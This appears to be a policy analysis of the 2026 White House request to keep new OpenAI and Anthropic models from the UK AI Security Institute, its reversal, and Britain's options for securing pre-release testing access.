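On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Citing a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, it said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, so there is little doubt that Washington made the request.

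Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports the American official's explanation that the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". A short delay for this purpose is sensible, since every additional copy or user of a dangerous model adds some risk. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so if American officials find a flaw and repair only their own systems, the delay leaves their allies exposed.

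The official's claim about the policy's age is harder to judge. In the House of Lords debate *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026), a British minister said in June that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had both Mythos and Fable before release. The institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September. Both facts fit the official's claim if American agencies had seen the models first, but Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* had noted that the June order provides for an exclusive American preview before any other trusted partner gets access, so the September request may have extended the same principle to an ally's government.

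Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute more than three weeks before the request became public. According to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Anthropic said at the launch that only a set of US organisations had the model, and that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. The US government clearly had some influence over who received the model, but it is less clear that the cyber director's request kept it from Britain. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* treats the request as the cause, while Mint reports only that Anthropic appears to have followed it. Mint's caution seems right, because Anthropic gave the institute no explanation and declined to comment to Politico.

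Less is known about what OpenAI did. It launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. ITPro took the reports to mean that UK AISI would not get the companies' new models, but neither company confirmed this. OpenAI had reason to take the request seriously. The same White House office had helped hold back GPT-5.6 in June, when Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*.

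The British government said in a statement that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, and that no country could tackle these risks alone. Officials played down the effect on the institute. Earlier that month, its director, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1, but argued that it still tested models representing "industry-wide capability jumps".

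His argument has some merit, because an institute can warn people about a new danger without seeing every model, provided it sees the first one to reach each new level of ability. But the developers, and now the American government, decide whether it gets to see that model. If they withhold only the most capable models, the institute could test nine out of ten models and still miss a new danger.

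The news came at a bad time for Prime Minister Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week offering Britain as an "honest broker" that could help draw up a single set of global principles and standards for AI.

Washington dropped its request within three weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the reversal followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The next day, he announced that Britain would keep its access to the most powerful models before release, and credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

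The 17-day interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe matches the time between the two newspaper reports. The actual gap was probably longer for at least one model, because UK AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, 40 days before the reversal. Neither NDTV Profit nor The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports whether Anthropic has since provided the model.

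According to The Straits Times, the reversal allows American developers to give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration, but doesn't require them to. OpenAI has since given Britain early access to GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Testing models built elsewhere

UK AISI now needs a developer's cooperation and at least the tolerance of the developer's government, and it can't compel either. Money and skill don't solve this problem, since the institute is the best-funded government testing body in the world and still lost access to a model.

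A rule that gives the American government first but not exclusive access can still leave an ally no time to test a model before its public release. Suppose American officials get a model on 1 June, trusted partners get it on 1 July and the public gets it on 15 August. If British staff have to wait for the Americans to finish, they can still have about six weeks to test it before the public launch. But if the developer skips the partner stage and releases the model publicly on 1 July, British staff have no time to test it first.

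The University of Surrey describes a paper that advises mid-sized countries to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments rather than rely on commercial contracts. It also recommends that governments add the loss of access to frontier AI to their national risk registers. Both suggestions fit what happened in September. The 2024 memorandum covered cooperation between two institutes, but Britain needed a promise about timing, such as delivery of each model within a week of the American test and at least ten working days before release. Such a promise could still fail, because a president can abandon an agreement that Congress has not approved, but breaking it would be more embarrassing than making an informal request to two companies.

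Britain could also pass a law requiring tests of models on sale in the country. Such a law would not cover models that developers keep for their own use, and it would have been little help with Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations.

Building British models would reduce the dependence, but the government has not committed nearly enough money to do it soon. The minister in the Lords debate cited £1.6 billion for national AI capabilities, including £500 million to invest in British AI firms. The Tony Blair Institute estimates that DeepMind alone was spending about twice that £500 million every year before its merger in 2023.

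Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI should depend less on early access. They suggest that it help British assurance firms grow and that it study how states could verify each other's claims about AI, where its distance from both superpowers could be an advantage. This is good advice, but such work would not fully replace early tests, because a hospital that learns of a danger on launch day has lost weeks it could have used to prepare.

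Countries that buy AI from abroad might do better by negotiating together. Japan, Canada, Australia, South Korea and Britain are all in the network, and an American developer would find it harder to ignore five large markets than one. They could agree that whichever institute gets a model first will warn the others, and they could ask developers for one joint test instead of five. The American government could still object because the developers are American, but it could object to an international tester based in Geneva for the same reason. A shared body would have avoided September's request only if the United States had already promised in a treaty not to make such requests.

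Britain is about to take over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, and Burnham wants its leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at their summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block any text that gave a foreign or international tester the right to examine American models.
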